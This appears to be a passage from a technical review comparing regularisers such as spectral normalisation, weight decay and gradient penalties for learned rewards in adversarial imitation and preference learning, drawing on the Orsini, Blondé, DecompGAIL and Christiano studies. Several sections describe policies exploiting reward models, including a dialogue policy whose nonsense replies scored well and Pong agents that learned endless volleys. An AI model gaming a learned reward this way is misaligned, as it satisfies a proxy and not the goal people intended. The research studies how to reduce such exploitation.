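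This worked well on small problems. An image classifier with a bound of 15.2 matched the 45% accuracy of an AdamW-trained network whose bound was 7,618.8, and its accuracy fell more slowly under deliberate distortions of the images. A small transformer with a bound below 2 predicted Shakespeare's text with 60% accuracy.

The constraint reduced accuracy much more at 145 million parameters, on text from the internet. A transformer with a bound of 10 predicted 21.2% of tokens correctly, compared with 39.4% for the unconstrained baseline. To match the baseline, Newhouse and colleagues had to loosen the limit on each matrix to 16 (in a rescaled spectral norm) and train on four times as much text. The bound for the whole network was then $10^{264}$.

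With a constant of $10^{264}$, the extrapolation inequality rules out nothing. The network was probably far less sensitive to changes in its input than this constant allows. Its largest internal activation on a batch of 393,000 tokens was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline, and it trained stably without the usual normalisation layers. So constraining the weights clearly changed the network's behaviour on ordinary text, but it gives no useful guarantee for the unusual text a policy might find while optimising a reward.

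Constraining only the final layer, which turns the transformer's internal features into a score, takes less compute. If that layer's weights have length 1, the reward is 1-Lipschitz in the features, meaning that two answers' rewards can differ by no more than the distance between their features. But the unconstrained layers below can still give two nearly identical answers very different features.

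## Large hyperparameter sweeps in adversarial imitation

Discriminators for simulated robots are usually small networks, so limiting their weights usefully is much easier than limiting a transformer's. In 2021, Orsini and colleagues ran the largest early test of discriminator regularisers in adversarial imitation learning. They compared spectral normalisation, weight decay and five other methods, and trained more than 500,000 policies. Most earlier comparisons changed one component of one algorithm and held everything else fixed, so their results can depend on the fixed settings.

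### Ten tasks and random settings

Five of the tasks come from OpenAI Gym, where the simulated bodies HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid learn to move. The other five use Adroit, a simulated five-fingered hand that turns a pen, opens a door or hammers in a nail. The door and hammer tasks each appear twice, once with human demonstrations and once with demonstrations from a trained policy. All the other demonstrations came from trained policies. Each task had 11 demonstration trajectories, and Orsini and colleagues kept only every twentieth state-action pair to make imitation harder.

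For each run they drew every setting at random, independently of the others. A first, wide sweep varied 57 settings and tried 12,083 configurations per task. They then removed the options that had clearly done badly and ran a main sweep of 43 settings, with 25,334 configurations per task. The regulariser was one of these settings and had eight equally likely values, which gives about 3,170 runs per value on each task in the main sweep:

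- no regulariser
- spectral normalisation, with each weight matrix held to a norm of 1
- weight decay through AdamW, with λ set to 0.3, 1, 3, 10 or 30
- a gradient penalty on the discriminator's raw output
- dropout, which sets randomly chosen inputs and hidden units to zero during training
- Mixup, which trains the discriminator on blends of an expert sample and a policy sample, with the labels blended in the same proportion
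- an entropy bonus, which favours outputs near ½
- PUGAIL, a different loss function that Xu and Denil proposed

PUGAIL addresses a flaw in the usual labels. An ordinary discriminator learns to label everything the policy does as 0, even after the policy has started to do the task well. Xu and Denil argue that the discriminator then has to look for irrelevant differences, because the relevant ones have gone. PUGAIL instead treats the policy's samples as a mixture, in which a share $\eta$ is as good as the expert's. Its loss is

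$$\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[-\log D] + \max\big(-\beta,\ \mathbb{E}_{\text{policy}}[-\log(1-D)] - \eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[-\log(1-D)]\big).$$

The subtraction removes the part of the policy's loss that its good samples should account for, and $\beta$ limits how far the difference can fall below zero. If the policy matches the expert exactly, the loss reduces to $-\eta\log D - (1-\eta)\log(1-D)$, which is lowest at $D = \eta$. With $\eta = 0.7$, the value that worked best on most tasks, the discriminator's output would then end at 0.7, compared with 0.5 for an ordinary discriminator.

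### Why the 95th percentile

Each run's score is its true return, averaged over ten evaluations during training and rescaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the demonstrator gets 1. Orsini and colleagues compared regularisers by reporting, for each one, the 95th percentile of scores across all the runs that used it.

The 95th percentile is roughly the performance a developer can expect from a small amount of tuning. Suppose a developer has chosen a regulariser, tries 13 random configurations of the other hyperparameters, and keeps the best. The chance that all 13 fall below the 95th percentile is $0.95^{13} \approx 0.51$, so the best one beats it about half the time. An average over all runs would be less informative, because many random configurations barely learn.

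The measure favours methods that are hard to misconfigure. Spectral normalisation had no coefficient to choose, whereas only one in five weight-decay runs was assigned the best λ. Orsini and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with each regulariser at its best coefficients, and the ranking did not change.

### Which regularisers helped, and where

Spectral normalisation performed best overall. Weight decay, dropout and the gradient penalty were only slightly worse, and about equal to one another. This surprised Orsini and colleagues, who had not seen weight decay or dropout used in adversarial imitation before.

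The benefit of regularisation depended heavily on the task. A follow-up experiment used the best values from the main sweep for all other settings and ran 30 random seeds with each regulariser. On HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, regularisation made little or no difference. Blondé and colleagues had concluded that a gradient penalty was necessary based on results from the same four tasks and a simpler fifth one.

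These four tasks left little room for improvement. The table gives the scores at the end of training in the main sweep, across all regularisers:

| Task | Demonstrator | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | trained policy | 1.18 | 1.23 |
| HalfCheetah | trained policy | 1.07 | 1.17 |
| Walker2d | trained policy | 0.99 | 1.04 |
| Ant | trained policy | 0.90 | 1.07 |
| Humanoid | trained policy | 0.51 | 1.01 |
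| Hammer | trained policy | 1.08 | 1.37 |
| Pen | trained policy | 0.74 | 1.11 |
| Door | trained policy | 0.72 | 1.04 |
| Hammer | person | 0.46 | 3.04 |
| Door | person | 0.25 | 2.29 |

The top 10% of random configurations on Hopper scored at least 18% above the demonstrator, while the configuration at the same percentile on Humanoid got only halfway to the demonstrator's score. Regularisation generally mattered more on Humanoid and the hand tasks, where several methods did similarly well. Spectral normalisation was among the best methods on every task except the two with human demonstrations, where PUGAIL did best.

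Regularisation in general also helped more with human demonstrations, and smaller discriminators and lower learning rates worked better with them. Orsini and colleagues infer that a discriminator overfits more easily to a person's idiosyncrasies, which may include pausing to think before acting, than to a trained policy's.

Another possible reason is that the human demonstrators could stop when they judged the task complete, but the policy always had to continue for 200 steps, so an exact match may have been impossible. Some of the hammer demonstrations also look like failures. The best hammer run with human data finished with a score of 5.55, which means its gain over a random policy was more than five times the demonstrators'. A policy that good is not imitating them closely, so a high score on this task reflects success more than resemblance. That may favour PUGAIL, which Xu and Denil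 designed to separate successes from failures. With only two human-data tasks, it's hard to tell which of these explanations is right.

### A decay coefficient of 10

The best weight decay coefficient in the sweep was λ = 10, far above the values usual in supervised learning. The sweep used AdamW from the Optax library, where the default is 0.0001, which is 100,000 times smaller.

The effect per step is less dramatic, because Optax multiplies λ by the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.00001, each step shrinks the weights by 10 × 0.00001 = 0.0001, or 0.01%. For λ = 10 the shrinkage at various learning rates is:

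| Learning rate | Shrinkage per step | Steps to halve an otherwise unchanged weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.001% | 69,000 |
| 0.00001 | 0.01% | 6,900 |
| 0.00003 | 0.03% | 2,300 |
| 0.0003 | 0.3% | 230 |

The main sweep updated the discriminator once per simulation step, so 6,900 updates correspond to about 35 episodes of a 200-step hand task. Shrinkage at λ = 10 and a learning rate of 0.00001 is only ten times faster than in the earlier example with λ = 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.001, because λ is a thousand times larger but the learning rate is a hundred times smaller.

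But λ also limits how large the weights can become. Adam usually moves a weight by at most about the learning rate in one step, so decay holds the size of each weight to about $1/\lambda$, just as it holds a matrix's spectral norm to $1/\lambda$ under Muon. With λ = 10, each weight stays below about 0.1 once training has run long enough. With λ = 0.01, the limit is 100, which is too high to matter in most small networks.

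Weight decay may have done almost as well as spectral normalisation because the two methods limit the discriminator's last layer about equally. The best discriminator had one hidden layer of 64 units feeding into a single output. If weight decay keeps each of the 64 output weights to at most 0.1 in magnitude, the last layer's norm is at most $0.1\times\sqrt{64} = 0.8$, while spectral normalisation would fix it at 1. Weight decay limits the first layer less tightly. With 23 inputs, for example, that layer's norm could reach $0.1\times\sqrt{64\times 23} \approx 3.8$. Both figures are worst cases, since the weights stay smaller when their gradients keep changing sign.

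A λ of 30 did worse than 10, so more decay was not always better. The optimum is based on results averaged over ten tasks and thousands of combinations of other settings, so the best λ for a particular task may be different.

### The discriminator's learning rate

Part of the gap between regularised and unregularised discriminators came from the learning rate. Orsini and colleagues drew the discriminator's rate from six values between 0.000001 and 0.0003. With no regulariser, with an entropy bonus or with PUGAIL, performance improved considerably as the rate fell and was best at the lowest value. Another sweep with lower rates brought no further gain. The other regularisers were much less sensitive to the rate and worked best at 0.00003.

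The best learning rate for an unregularised discriminator was 100 to 300 times lower than the best rate for the policy, which was between 0.0001 and 0.0003. Only one run in six used that discriminator rate, so a developer who tried 13 random configurations would get it about twice. The ranking by 95th percentile therefore makes unregularised discriminators look worse than they would with a tuned learning rate.

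A discriminator trained with a low learning rate has some of the desirable properties of a regularised one. At a learning rate of 0.000001, Adam needs roughly 100,000 steps to move a weight by 0.1, so the discriminator cannot quickly learn to separate the policy's latest behaviour from the expert's, and the reward changes gradually. Gogianu and colleagues found something similar in value networks, where smaller update steps alone recovered the gains from spectral normalisation.

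Orsini and colleagues suggest that a low learning rate acts as a regulariser when nothing else restrains the inside of the network. They point out that PUGAIL and the entropy bonus change only the loss. A gradient penalty is also a term in the loss, so the distinction is not quite clean. The important difference may be that a gradient penalty limits how sharply the output responds to the input, while PUGAIL and the entropy bonus do not.

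A low learning rate only partly substituted for regularisation. The follow-up with 30 seeds used the best learning rate on each task for each regulariser and for the unregularised discriminator, and regularisation still helped on the harder tasks.

### The scale of the observations

The effect of the regulariser also depended on observation normalisation, especially on the Ant task. Normalisation shifts and rescales each input, such as a joint angle, to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Orsini and colleagues tried computing the original mean and standard deviation from the demonstrations, computing them from the policy's own experience, and skipping normalisation. This choice often affected performance more than the choice of reinforcement-learning algorithm did, and the best option varied between tasks.

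Spectral normalisation can be expected to interact with input scaling, because a Lipschitz limit depends on the units of the input. Suppose a joint angle has a standard deviation of 0.01 in the demonstrations. Rescaling it to unit standard deviation multiplies it by 100, so a discriminator that is 1-Lipschitz in the rescaled input can have a slope of 100 in the original one. If the policy holds that joint 0.05 away from the expert's position, the discriminator's raw outputs can differ by up to 5 with rescaling, but by at most 0.05 without it. The same spectral normalisation can therefore be very strict or hardly restrictive, and a paper that doesn't report the input scaling leaves out much of what determines its strength.

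### A smaller re-test in 2025

*Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation* (2025) reports that spectral normalisation appeared to make training more stable and improve performance when applied to the discriminator, but made no noticeable difference on the value network. An L2 penalty appeared to stabilise training in the paper's one real-world experiment, but the simulated experiments did not use it. These observations are informal, without tests of statistical significance.

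A more systematic comparison gave a very different ranking. Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, were looking for a better formula to convert the discriminator's output into a reward. They had a language model propose 200 formulas, trained policies with each, and kept those whose policies came closest to the expert's behaviour. With $z$ for the discriminator's raw output, the winner was

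$$r(z) = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}\,\big(\tanh(z)+1\big).$$

Chirra and colleagues call the resulting algorithm DAIL. Its reward always lies between 0 and 1, whereas GAIL's reward, $\log(1+e^z)$, has no upper limit. At $z = -2$, which they associate with nearly random behaviour, the reward is 0.13 under GAIL and 0.002 under DAIL.

They then compared the two rewards under five kinds of discriminator regularisation, using settings from Orsini and colleagues. The tasks were three games from MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, with ten demonstrations per game. The figures below are normalised true returns averaged over 16 seeds, written as GAIL/DAIL. Standard errors are at most 0.10 for a single game and 0.05 overall.

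| Regulariser | Asterix | Breakout | SpaceInvaders | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.18 / 0.88 | 0.76 / 0.81 | 0.61 / 0.71 | 0.85 / 0.80 |
| Weight decay | 1.44 / 1.33 | 0.52 / 0.74 | 0.34 / 0.81 | 0.76 / 0.96 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.48 / 0.12 | 0.89 / 0.91 | 0.81 / 0.80 | 0.73 / 0.61 |
| Spectral normalisation | 0.22 / 0.92 | 0.33 / 0.77 | 0.42 / 0.70 | 0.32 / 0.80 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.52 / 0.66 | 0.85 / 1.01 | 0.81 / 0.90 | 0.73 / 0.85 |

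Spectral normalisation, the best regulariser overall in 2021, was the worst choice for GAIL. It lowered the overall return from 0.85 to 0.32 and hurt performance in all three games. With DAIL's reward it made no difference overall. Weight decay gave DAIL its best overall result, but GAIL did slightly worse with it than with no regulariser.

The overall figures depend heavily on Asterix, where weight decay helped both algorithms and the gradient penalty hurt both. On Breakout and SpaceInvaders alone, DAIL averages 0.96 with a gradient penalty and 0.78 with weight decay, which reverses their overall order. GAIL averages 0.83 with a gradient penalty and 0.43 with weight decay.

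The different effects of spectral normalisation on the two rewards may come from how it compresses $z$. If $z$ stays close to 0, GAIL's reward is about 0.69 for nearly everything, so the policy gains more from surviving than from imitating. Raising $z$ from 0 to 0.1 increases DAIL's reward by 15%, compared with 7% for GAIL's. Chirra and colleagues did not test this explanation.

The re-test does not overturn the 2021 ranking, because too much else differed between the two studies. Chirra and colleagues trained policies with PPO, an algorithm that Orsini and colleagues had dropped after the wide sweep because it needed far more experience. They also tested on games instead of continuous control and did not retune the regularisers. Their listed discriminator learning rate is 0.0003, the highest value in the 2021 sweep. If they used it with λ = 10, weight decay removed 0.3% of each weight per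 update.

The comparison between rewards is also slightly biased. Chirra and colleagues searched for DAIL's formula on SpaceInvaders, one of the three test games, and their standard discriminator used a gradient penalty. DAIL's scores with a gradient penalty may therefore overstate its performance. Still, a drop from 0.85 to 0.32 is about eight standard errors, so spectral normalisation with borrowed settings can seriously harm performance.

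### Did the regularisers reduce over-optimisation?

Both experiments measured how regularisation affected true return. The 2021 sweep is good evidence that several regularisers improve it on hard control tasks, across a wide range of other hyperparameter settings. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) cites the sweep for that finding, but notes that the effect depends on other choices in the algorithm. Neither experiment reports the learned reward alongside the true one, so neither can show directly whether regularisation reduced over-optimisation.

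If every run in the 2021 sweep finished at or above its own average score over training, each percentile of the final scores would be at least as high as the same percentile of the averages. On nine of the ten tasks, the 90th percentile of the final scores was higher. On Humanoid, for example, it was 0.51, compared with 0.29 for the averages. This indirectly suggests that the better configurations mostly kept their gains, which would leave little late decline for a regulariser to prevent.

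The exception was the door task with human demonstrations, where the 90th percentile was 0.25 for final scores and 0.30 for averages, so some runs must have finished below their own average. Over-optimisation, unstable training or the way policies were initialised could have caused this. About half the policies were first trained to copy the demonstrations directly, and Orsini and colleagues observed that such policies often got worse as soon as adversarial training began, because the discriminator and value network were still random.

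GAIL's reward favours long episodes, which also inflates true return on the five of the ten tasks where better behaviour leads to longer episodes. Orsini and colleagues tested a correction that removes this incentive, and it eliminated the large advantage GAIL's reward had over the alternatives on these tasks. About half the runs in the main sweep lacked the correction. Chirra and colleagues also let episode length vary in their games, because fixing it had made performance much worse.

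A regulariser can improve the learned reward for reasons other than smoothness. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* notes that a squared penalty on the reward limits its size without necessarily making it smooth. Orsini and colleagues released their code and raw results, so other researchers could rerun the better configurations, save the discriminators during training, and check whether regularised discriminators overrate later behaviour less than unregularised ones.

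## Ablations within single imitation algorithms

A sweep over random settings shows which regularisers tend to help, but not whether a particular algorithm would fail without one. Changing only the discriminator's regulariser within a single algorithm tests this more directly, although the results may hold only for the settings used.

### A gradient penalty that looked indispensable

Blondé and colleagues claimed that off-policy adversarial imitation learns almost nothing unless the learned reward is Lipschitz. An off-policy algorithm trains on stored experience from earlier versions of the policy, which saves simulation time but makes training less stable. Their algorithm, SAM (Sample-efficient Adversarial Mimic), stores up to 100,000 recent steps, trains the discriminator to separate them from the expert's, and recomputes the stored rewards with the latest discriminator.

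The tasks were simulated bodies from OpenAI Gym and an easier balancing task, the inverted double pendulum. The experts' average returns ranged from 4,112 on Hopper to 9,340 on the pendulum. Each policy learned from ten demonstrations, thinned to about 50 steps each, and every variant ran with five random seeds for the same number of hours. Blondé and colleagues plot the returns as curves and describe the outcomes as follows:

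| Discriminator | True return |
|---|---|
| No constraint | almost none |
| Spectral normalisation | slightly better |
| Spectral normalisation and label smoothing | considerably better, but far below the expert |
| Gradient penalty | near the expert |
| Gradient penalty and label smoothing | barely different from the penalty alone |

Label smoothing replaces the expert's label of 1 with a random number between 0.7 and 1.2, which discourages confident predictions by the discriminator. The gap between the penalised and unpenalised versions was large on every task except the pendulum.

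The result did not carry over to on-policy training, which uses only fresh experience from the current policy. In that setting, policies reached peak performance without a gradient penalty, and on Ant and HalfCheetah they reached it sooner. The penalty sped up learning on Hopper and Walker2d and gave the best result on Humanoid. Blondé and colleagues attribute the difference to how SAM learns its value function, by fitting each estimate partly to its own estimates for later states. A sharp peak in the reward can then spread through those estimates, whereas averaging over whole episodes would dilute it.

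They also measured how smooth each discriminator was along the policy's own behaviour. Each step got a score of

$$\exp\left(-\max(0,\ \|\nabla D\| - 1)^2\right),$$

which is 1 wherever the slope of $D$ is at most 1, 0.37 where the slope is 2, and 0.02 where it is 3. Without a penalty the score stayed near 0. With a penalty strength of 10 it was 1 on every task, and weaker penalties, down to 0.001, gave progressively lower scores. The true return rose and fell with the score.

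The location of the penalty mattered too. The standard version, which penalises points between the expert's samples and the policy's, gave the highest and steadiest returns. Two alternatives penalised random points around the expert's samples or around the policy's. Their smoothness scores were between 0.1 and 0.7, their returns were usually lower, and they became unstable late in training on Walker2d and HalfCheetah. Blondé and colleagues suggest that the standard version creates a smooth path of rising reward from the policy's current behaviour to the expert's. The alternatives also added noise with a variance of 10 to observations that lie between −5 and 5, so many of the points they penalised were far from anything the expert or the policy did. This may be a simpler explanation for their worse results.

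### Smooth but too flat

In one of the failed variants, spectral normalisation covered every layer of the discriminator, according to the paper's appendix. This limits the slope of the raw output $z$ to about 1. Since $D = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ changes by at most a quarter as much as $z$, the slope of $D$ could not exceed about 0.25. This limit is four times stricter than the gradient penalty's target, yet the policies did badly. Blondé and colleagues call the gradient penalty both necessary and sufficient for near-expert performance in their setting, but this result shows that a smooth reward was not sufficient.

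The normalised discriminator may have been too flat. If the expert's behaviour and the policy's are 0.2 apart, spectral normalisation lets $D$ separate them only to about 0.525 for the expert and 0.475 for the policy. A slope of 1 in $D$ allows 0.6 and 0.4, a gap four times as wide. The units of the input matter here, as they did in the sweep. Blondé and colleagues did not rescale the discriminator's observations, because rescaling mostly hurt performance with the gradient penalty. They also tried a gradient penalty with a target slope of 0 instead of 1, which performed poorly unless the penalty was very weak. That result fits the same explanation.

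The appendix lists spectral normalisation as the discriminator's default, which suggests that the penalised runs used both methods. The smoothness scores rule out full normalisation in at least the unpenalised and weakly penalised runs, because a score near 0 requires a slope well above 1, which a fully normalised discriminator could not have had.

### Is a Lipschitz reward necessary?

Orsini and colleagues' sweep contradicts the claim that the constraint is necessary, because they got excellent results on Hopper, HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Ant without any explicit regulariser. Their main experiments used off-policy algorithms too.

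A single configuration can show that a regulariser is sufficient but not that it is necessary, which would require every configuration without it to fail. Blondé and colleagues limit their claim to their own computational setting, but that setting was unfavourable to an unregularised discriminator. They trained the discriminator at a learning rate of 0.0005, 500 times the rate at which unregularised discriminators in the sweep did best (0.000001). The ablation may therefore mainly show that a discriminator with a high learning rate needs some constraint.

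The same problem affects Blondé and colleagues' test of PUGAIL, the loss that treats the policy's samples as a mixture of good and bad. They set the assumed share of good samples to 0.25, but the sweep found that 0.7 worked best on most tasks. In their test, PUGAIL failed to produce expert-like behaviour on any task, and on Hopper its return levelled off at about 1,000, roughly a quarter of the expert's. Hopper gives a reward of about one per step for staying upright, and an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, so the policy probably learned little beyond standing.

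They responded to the sweep in a revised version of their paper. They point out that its best regularisers included spectral normalisation and the gradient penalty, which enforce smoothness explicitly. They argue that weight decay and dropout, which performed nearly as well, encourage smoothness implicitly. Decay on the last layer limits how far the output can move, while dropout at rate $r$ multiplies each layer's Lipschitz constant by $1-r$. With two layers and a rate of 0.5, for instance, the bound on the network's Lipschitz constant would fall to a quarter of its value without dropout.

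This is a reasonable account of why weight decay and dropout work, although the dropout argument holds only if the weights do not grow during training to compensate. It does not explain why some unregularised discriminators succeeded. A low learning rate might have kept those smooth as well, but if every successful method counts as implicitly smooth, the claim that smoothness is necessary cannot be refuted. Blondé and colleagues' smoothness score could test this. The case for smoothness would be much stronger if discriminators trained with a low learning rate, weight decay or dropout all scored near 1 when they worked and near 0 when they failed. If some worked with steep slopes, a Lipschitz reward would not be necessary.

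The informal remarks on spectral normalisation in *Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation* have the same limitation, because they cover only one algorithm with one set of design choices.

### Why one discriminator had no weight decay

None of the comparisons above includes weight decay. Two of the same researchers, Blondé and Kalousis, had earlier introduced SAM in *Sample-Efficient Imitation Learning via Generative Adversarial Nets* (2019), where they applied weight decay to the value network but not to the discriminator. They left it off the discriminator because, they wrote, it had been "proven to cause the Wasserstein GAN critic" to diverge, citing Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues' *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2017).

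That overstates the evidence. Gulrajani and colleagues mainly studied weight clipping, which forces every weight into a fixed range. They found that clipping made optimisation difficult and could produce a badly shaped discriminator, and they reported similar problems with weight decay. This was an experimental observation, not a proof, and it concerned a different loss.

A Wasserstein GAN is an image-generating network whose discriminator (the "critic") outputs an unlimited score instead of a probability. Its loss is the average score on generated images minus the average score on real ones. Take a three-layer ReLU network without biases and multiply all its weights by $c$. The scores grow by $c^3$, but an L2 penalty grows only by $c^2$. If the gap between the two averages was originally $m$ and the squared weights summed to $S$, the loss is

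$$-m\,c^3 + \frac{\lambda}{2}S\,c^2.$$

With $m = 1$, $S = 30$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, this is $-c^3 + 1.5c^2$, which peaks at $c = 1$. Training shrinks the weights to zero if $c$ starts below 1 and enlarges them without limit if it starts above 1. A larger $\lambda$ only moves the peak, so no decay coefficient makes the critic settle at a useful size.

SAM's discriminator uses the cross-entropy loss, which can't fall below zero. Once the discriminator classifies its samples confidently, larger weights barely reduce the loss but keep increasing the weight decay penalty, so the weights settle at a finite size. The objection to weight decay therefore does not apply to this kind of discriminator, and weight decay performed well on such discriminators in the 2021 sweep.

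### Misleading traffic

The experiments so far test whether regularisation produces a better policy. *DecompGAIL* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a study of simulated traffic, comes closer to testing whether regularisation corrects a known error in the learned reward. The study trained a policy to drive every vehicle in a scene, using recorded traffic from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset as demonstrations. In the usual method, parameter-sharing GAIL (PS-GAIL), all vehicles share one policy and one discriminator, which scores each vehicle from its surroundings.

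A car can lose reward because of what other vehicles do. If two nearby cars collide, the discriminator gives the whole scene a low score, even if the car itself drove perfectly, because recorded traffic rarely contains such collisions. As Guo and colleagues added more neighbouring vehicles to the discriminator's input, its average score fell and its scores became more erratic.

This error makes the learned reward too low for good behaviour, so it isn't over-optimisation.

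Guo and colleagues' remedy, DecompGAIL, changes the discriminator's inputs. One part scores a vehicle's movement relative to the map, and another scores its movement relative to each neighbour separately, with more weight on closer neighbours. Neither part can detect a collision between two other cars. The method also adds a share of nearby vehicles' rewards to each vehicle's own, so that vehicles do not improve by making their neighbours do worse.

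To test whether smoothness could have the same effect, they added three gradient penalties to each discriminator. WGAN-GP is the standard version, while R1 pushes the discriminator's slope towards 0 at expert samples and R2 does so at policy samples. The table gives realism scores on 880 validation scenes. Higher is better in every column, including collisions and driving off the road. The first row shows the policy before adversarial training, when it had only learned to copy recorded movements.

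| Method | Overall | Collision | Off-road | Map-based | Interactive | Kinematic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying only | 0.7836 | 0.9667 | – | 0.8926 | 0.8204 | 0.5077 |
| PS-GAIL | 0.7674 | 0.9494 | 0.9464 | 0.8864 | 0.8012 | 0.4830 |
| PS-GAIL + WGAN-GP | 0.7723 | 0.9538 | 0.9322 | 0.8654 | 0.8111 | 0.5011 |
| PS-GAIL + R1 | 0.7776 | 0.9704 | 0.9370 | 0.8814 | 0.8198 | 0.5011 |
| PS-GAIL + R2 | 0.7706 | 0.9484 | 0.9258 | 0.8736 | 0.8091 | 0.5037 |
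| DecompGAIL | 0.7889 | 0.9837 | 0.9529 | 0.8948 | 0.8283 | 0.5148 |
| DecompGAIL + WGAN-GP | 0.7865 | 0.9796 | 0.9441 | 0.8894 | 0.8255 | 0.5186 |
| DecompGAIL + R1 | 0.7861 | 0.9734 | 0.9493 | 0.8928 | 0.8233 | 0.5157 |
| DecompGAIL + R2 | 0.7840 | 0.9743 | 0.9469 | 0.8900 | 0.8212 | 0.5145 |

Every penalty improved PS-GAIL's overall realism, and R1, the best of them, closed almost half the gap to DecompGAIL. But PS-GAIL without a penalty had made the policy less realistic than it was before adversarial training, and R1 recovered only about 60% of that loss. The policy therefore scored higher on overall realism before adversarial training than after PS-GAIL with any of the penalties.

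Guo and colleagues think the penalties helped by making the discriminator's scores less variable. The discriminator still received the irrelevant interactions as input, and a smoothness penalty does not specifically train it to ignore them.

With DecompGAIL, all three penalties reduced overall realism. Guo and colleagues argue that the discriminator needs sharp boundaries for collisions and driving off the road. A smooth discriminator can't give very different scores to two cars passing 10 centimetres apart and two cars touching. The same problem arises when the true reward has a large Lipschitz constant, because a flat learned reward has to be wrong somewhere.

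The off-road scores support the argument, since they fell with every penalty on both discriminators. The collision scores also fell with every penalty on DecompGAIL, but two of the three penalties raised them on PS-GAIL, with R1 raising them by 0.021. A sharp boundary may be worth protecting only once the discriminator's output depends on the right vehicles. The table gives one figure per variant and no spread between runs, so the small differences among the DecompGAIL rows could be partly chance.

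Guo and colleagues list Adam with a weight decay of 0.01, but they did not vary the decay. At the discriminator's learning rate of 0.0001, decoupled decay would remove one millionth of each weight per step. Two passes through 487,000 training scenes in batches of 80 take about 12,000 steps, so decay would have shrunk an otherwise unchanged weight by about 1%.

### Cues that separate the data but not the behaviour

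Irrelevant neighbours are one case of a more general problem. *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2019) describes how discriminators that learn from images come to rely on spurious cues, which distinguish the expert's recordings from the policy's but have nothing to do with the task. Early in training, the discriminator can use either relevant or spurious features. As the policy improves, the relevant differences shrink and the discriminator relies more on the spurious features, much as Xu and Denil argued. Limited expert data, high-dimensional images and extra objects in the scene make this worse.

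Limiting the size of the weights does not stop this shift. For example, a linear discriminator might have two inputs, task progress and lighting brightness, and a weight vector of length at most 1. The weight vector separates the average expert sample from the average policy sample most widely when it points along the difference between them.

| Stage | Gap in progress | Gap in brightness | Weight on progress | Weight on brightness |
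|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 1 | 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.20 |
| Late | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.89 |

The weight vector has the same length at both stages, so spectral normalisation would permit both. Yet the reward for further progress has more than halved, and brightness now accounts for four times as much of the separation as progress does. A tighter limit would shrink both weights by the same proportion. The policy gets less guidance on the task if it can't affect the lighting, but if the cue is something it can affect, it will learn to imitate the cue.

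General-purpose regularisation that enforces smoothness can suppress a faint spurious cue, because a 1-Lipschitz discriminator's output can change by at most 0.001 for a brightness difference of 0.001. Suppressing a large cue, such as a different background, requires a method that identifies it as irrelevant.

*Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* therefore constrains the discriminator to focus on task-relevant patterns. *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023) builds on invariant risk minimisation, which looks for features whose relationship to the label stays the same across subsets of the data. In a standard example of what goes wrong without such features, a classifier tells cows from camels by the grass or sand behind them, so it fails on a cow at the beach. According to the paper, a discriminator with a similar flaw can lead the policy into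 states that do not correspond to any meaningful behaviour.

### Nonsense that scores well

In *Limitation Learning*, Kasmanoff and Zalkikar (2025) looked directly for bad behaviour that a discriminator rewards. They used adversarial imitation to train a small dialogue model on film lines, with replies of at most five tokens, and then gave the discriminator random five-token sequences. Most got low rewards, but a few nonsensical ones got high rewards.

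The policy's highest-scoring replies included "ok what ?", in answer to "i was just wondering", and "she good ?", in answer to "alone at last". Replies made up only of question marks were among the lowest-scoring. Kasmanoff and Zalkikar conclude that the discriminator valued the presence of both words and punctuation, which is a much weaker test than whether a reply makes sense.

The vocabulary had 1,929 tokens, which allows about 27 quadrillion five-token sequences. If only one in a million fooled the discriminator, that would still be about 27 billion sequences. A policy might not find them or keep exploiting them, especially if the discriminator keeps retraining.

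Kasmanoff and Zalkikar did not compare regularisers, so their experiment shows that the errors exist but not what would reduce them. Smoothness might not help much here, because one wrong word can turn a sentence into nonsense, and a discriminator that must change slowly can't penalise that heavily. Their model represents each token as a vector of length 1, and two unrelated vectors of that length are about 1.4 apart. Swapping one word of a good reply for an unrelated one can therefore lower a 1-Lipschitz discriminator's raw output by at most about 1.4. If the good reply had a $D$ of 0.9, the altered one would still get at least 0.69.

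## Preference-learning experiments in games and simulated robotics

An experimenter can freeze a reward model, train a policy against it, and score the policy with the simulator's true reward. This makes over-optimisation easier to see than with a discriminator that keeps changing. Several groups have done this with reward models that already had weight decay or an L2 penalty, but far fewer have removed the regulariser to measure its effect.

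### Removing the L2 penalty

Christiano and colleagues gave their reward model several safeguards that had helped in early trials, then tested the design by changing one thing at a time. In one variant they removed the L2 penalty and kept only dropout. In the others they:

- picked comparisons at random, instead of choosing those on which several reward models disagreed
- trained a single reward model instead of averaging an ensemble
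- used only comparisons from the start of training
- shortened the clips to a single frame (robotics only)
- fitted the model to true scores instead of comparisons

Each variant was run five times on simulated robots, with 700 comparisons per run, and three times on Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons per run. A program labelled the comparisons using the true reward.

The results appear as learning curves for each task, without a table of scores, and the discussion does not mention the variant without the L2 penalty. It focuses on the variant that used only early comparisons, which produced bizarre behaviour such as endless volleys in Pong. This variant still had the L2 penalty, so the penalty did not stop policies from exploiting a reward model whose training data was out of date.

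Each robotics reward model had room to overfit, because about 37% of its comparisons were held out for validation, leaving roughly 440 to fit a network with more than 4,000 weights. But even a large gap between the curves with and without the penalty would be hard to interpret. The experiments still used an ensemble, and averaging several models dilutes an error that only one of them makes. The answers also contained no mistakes, so the reward model had no wrong labels to memorise, and limiting the weights has the clearest advantage when some labels are wrong.

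New comparisons also kept correcting the reward model throughout training. An L2 penalty should matter most without that correction, but the ablation included no variant that removed both the penalty and the later comparisons.

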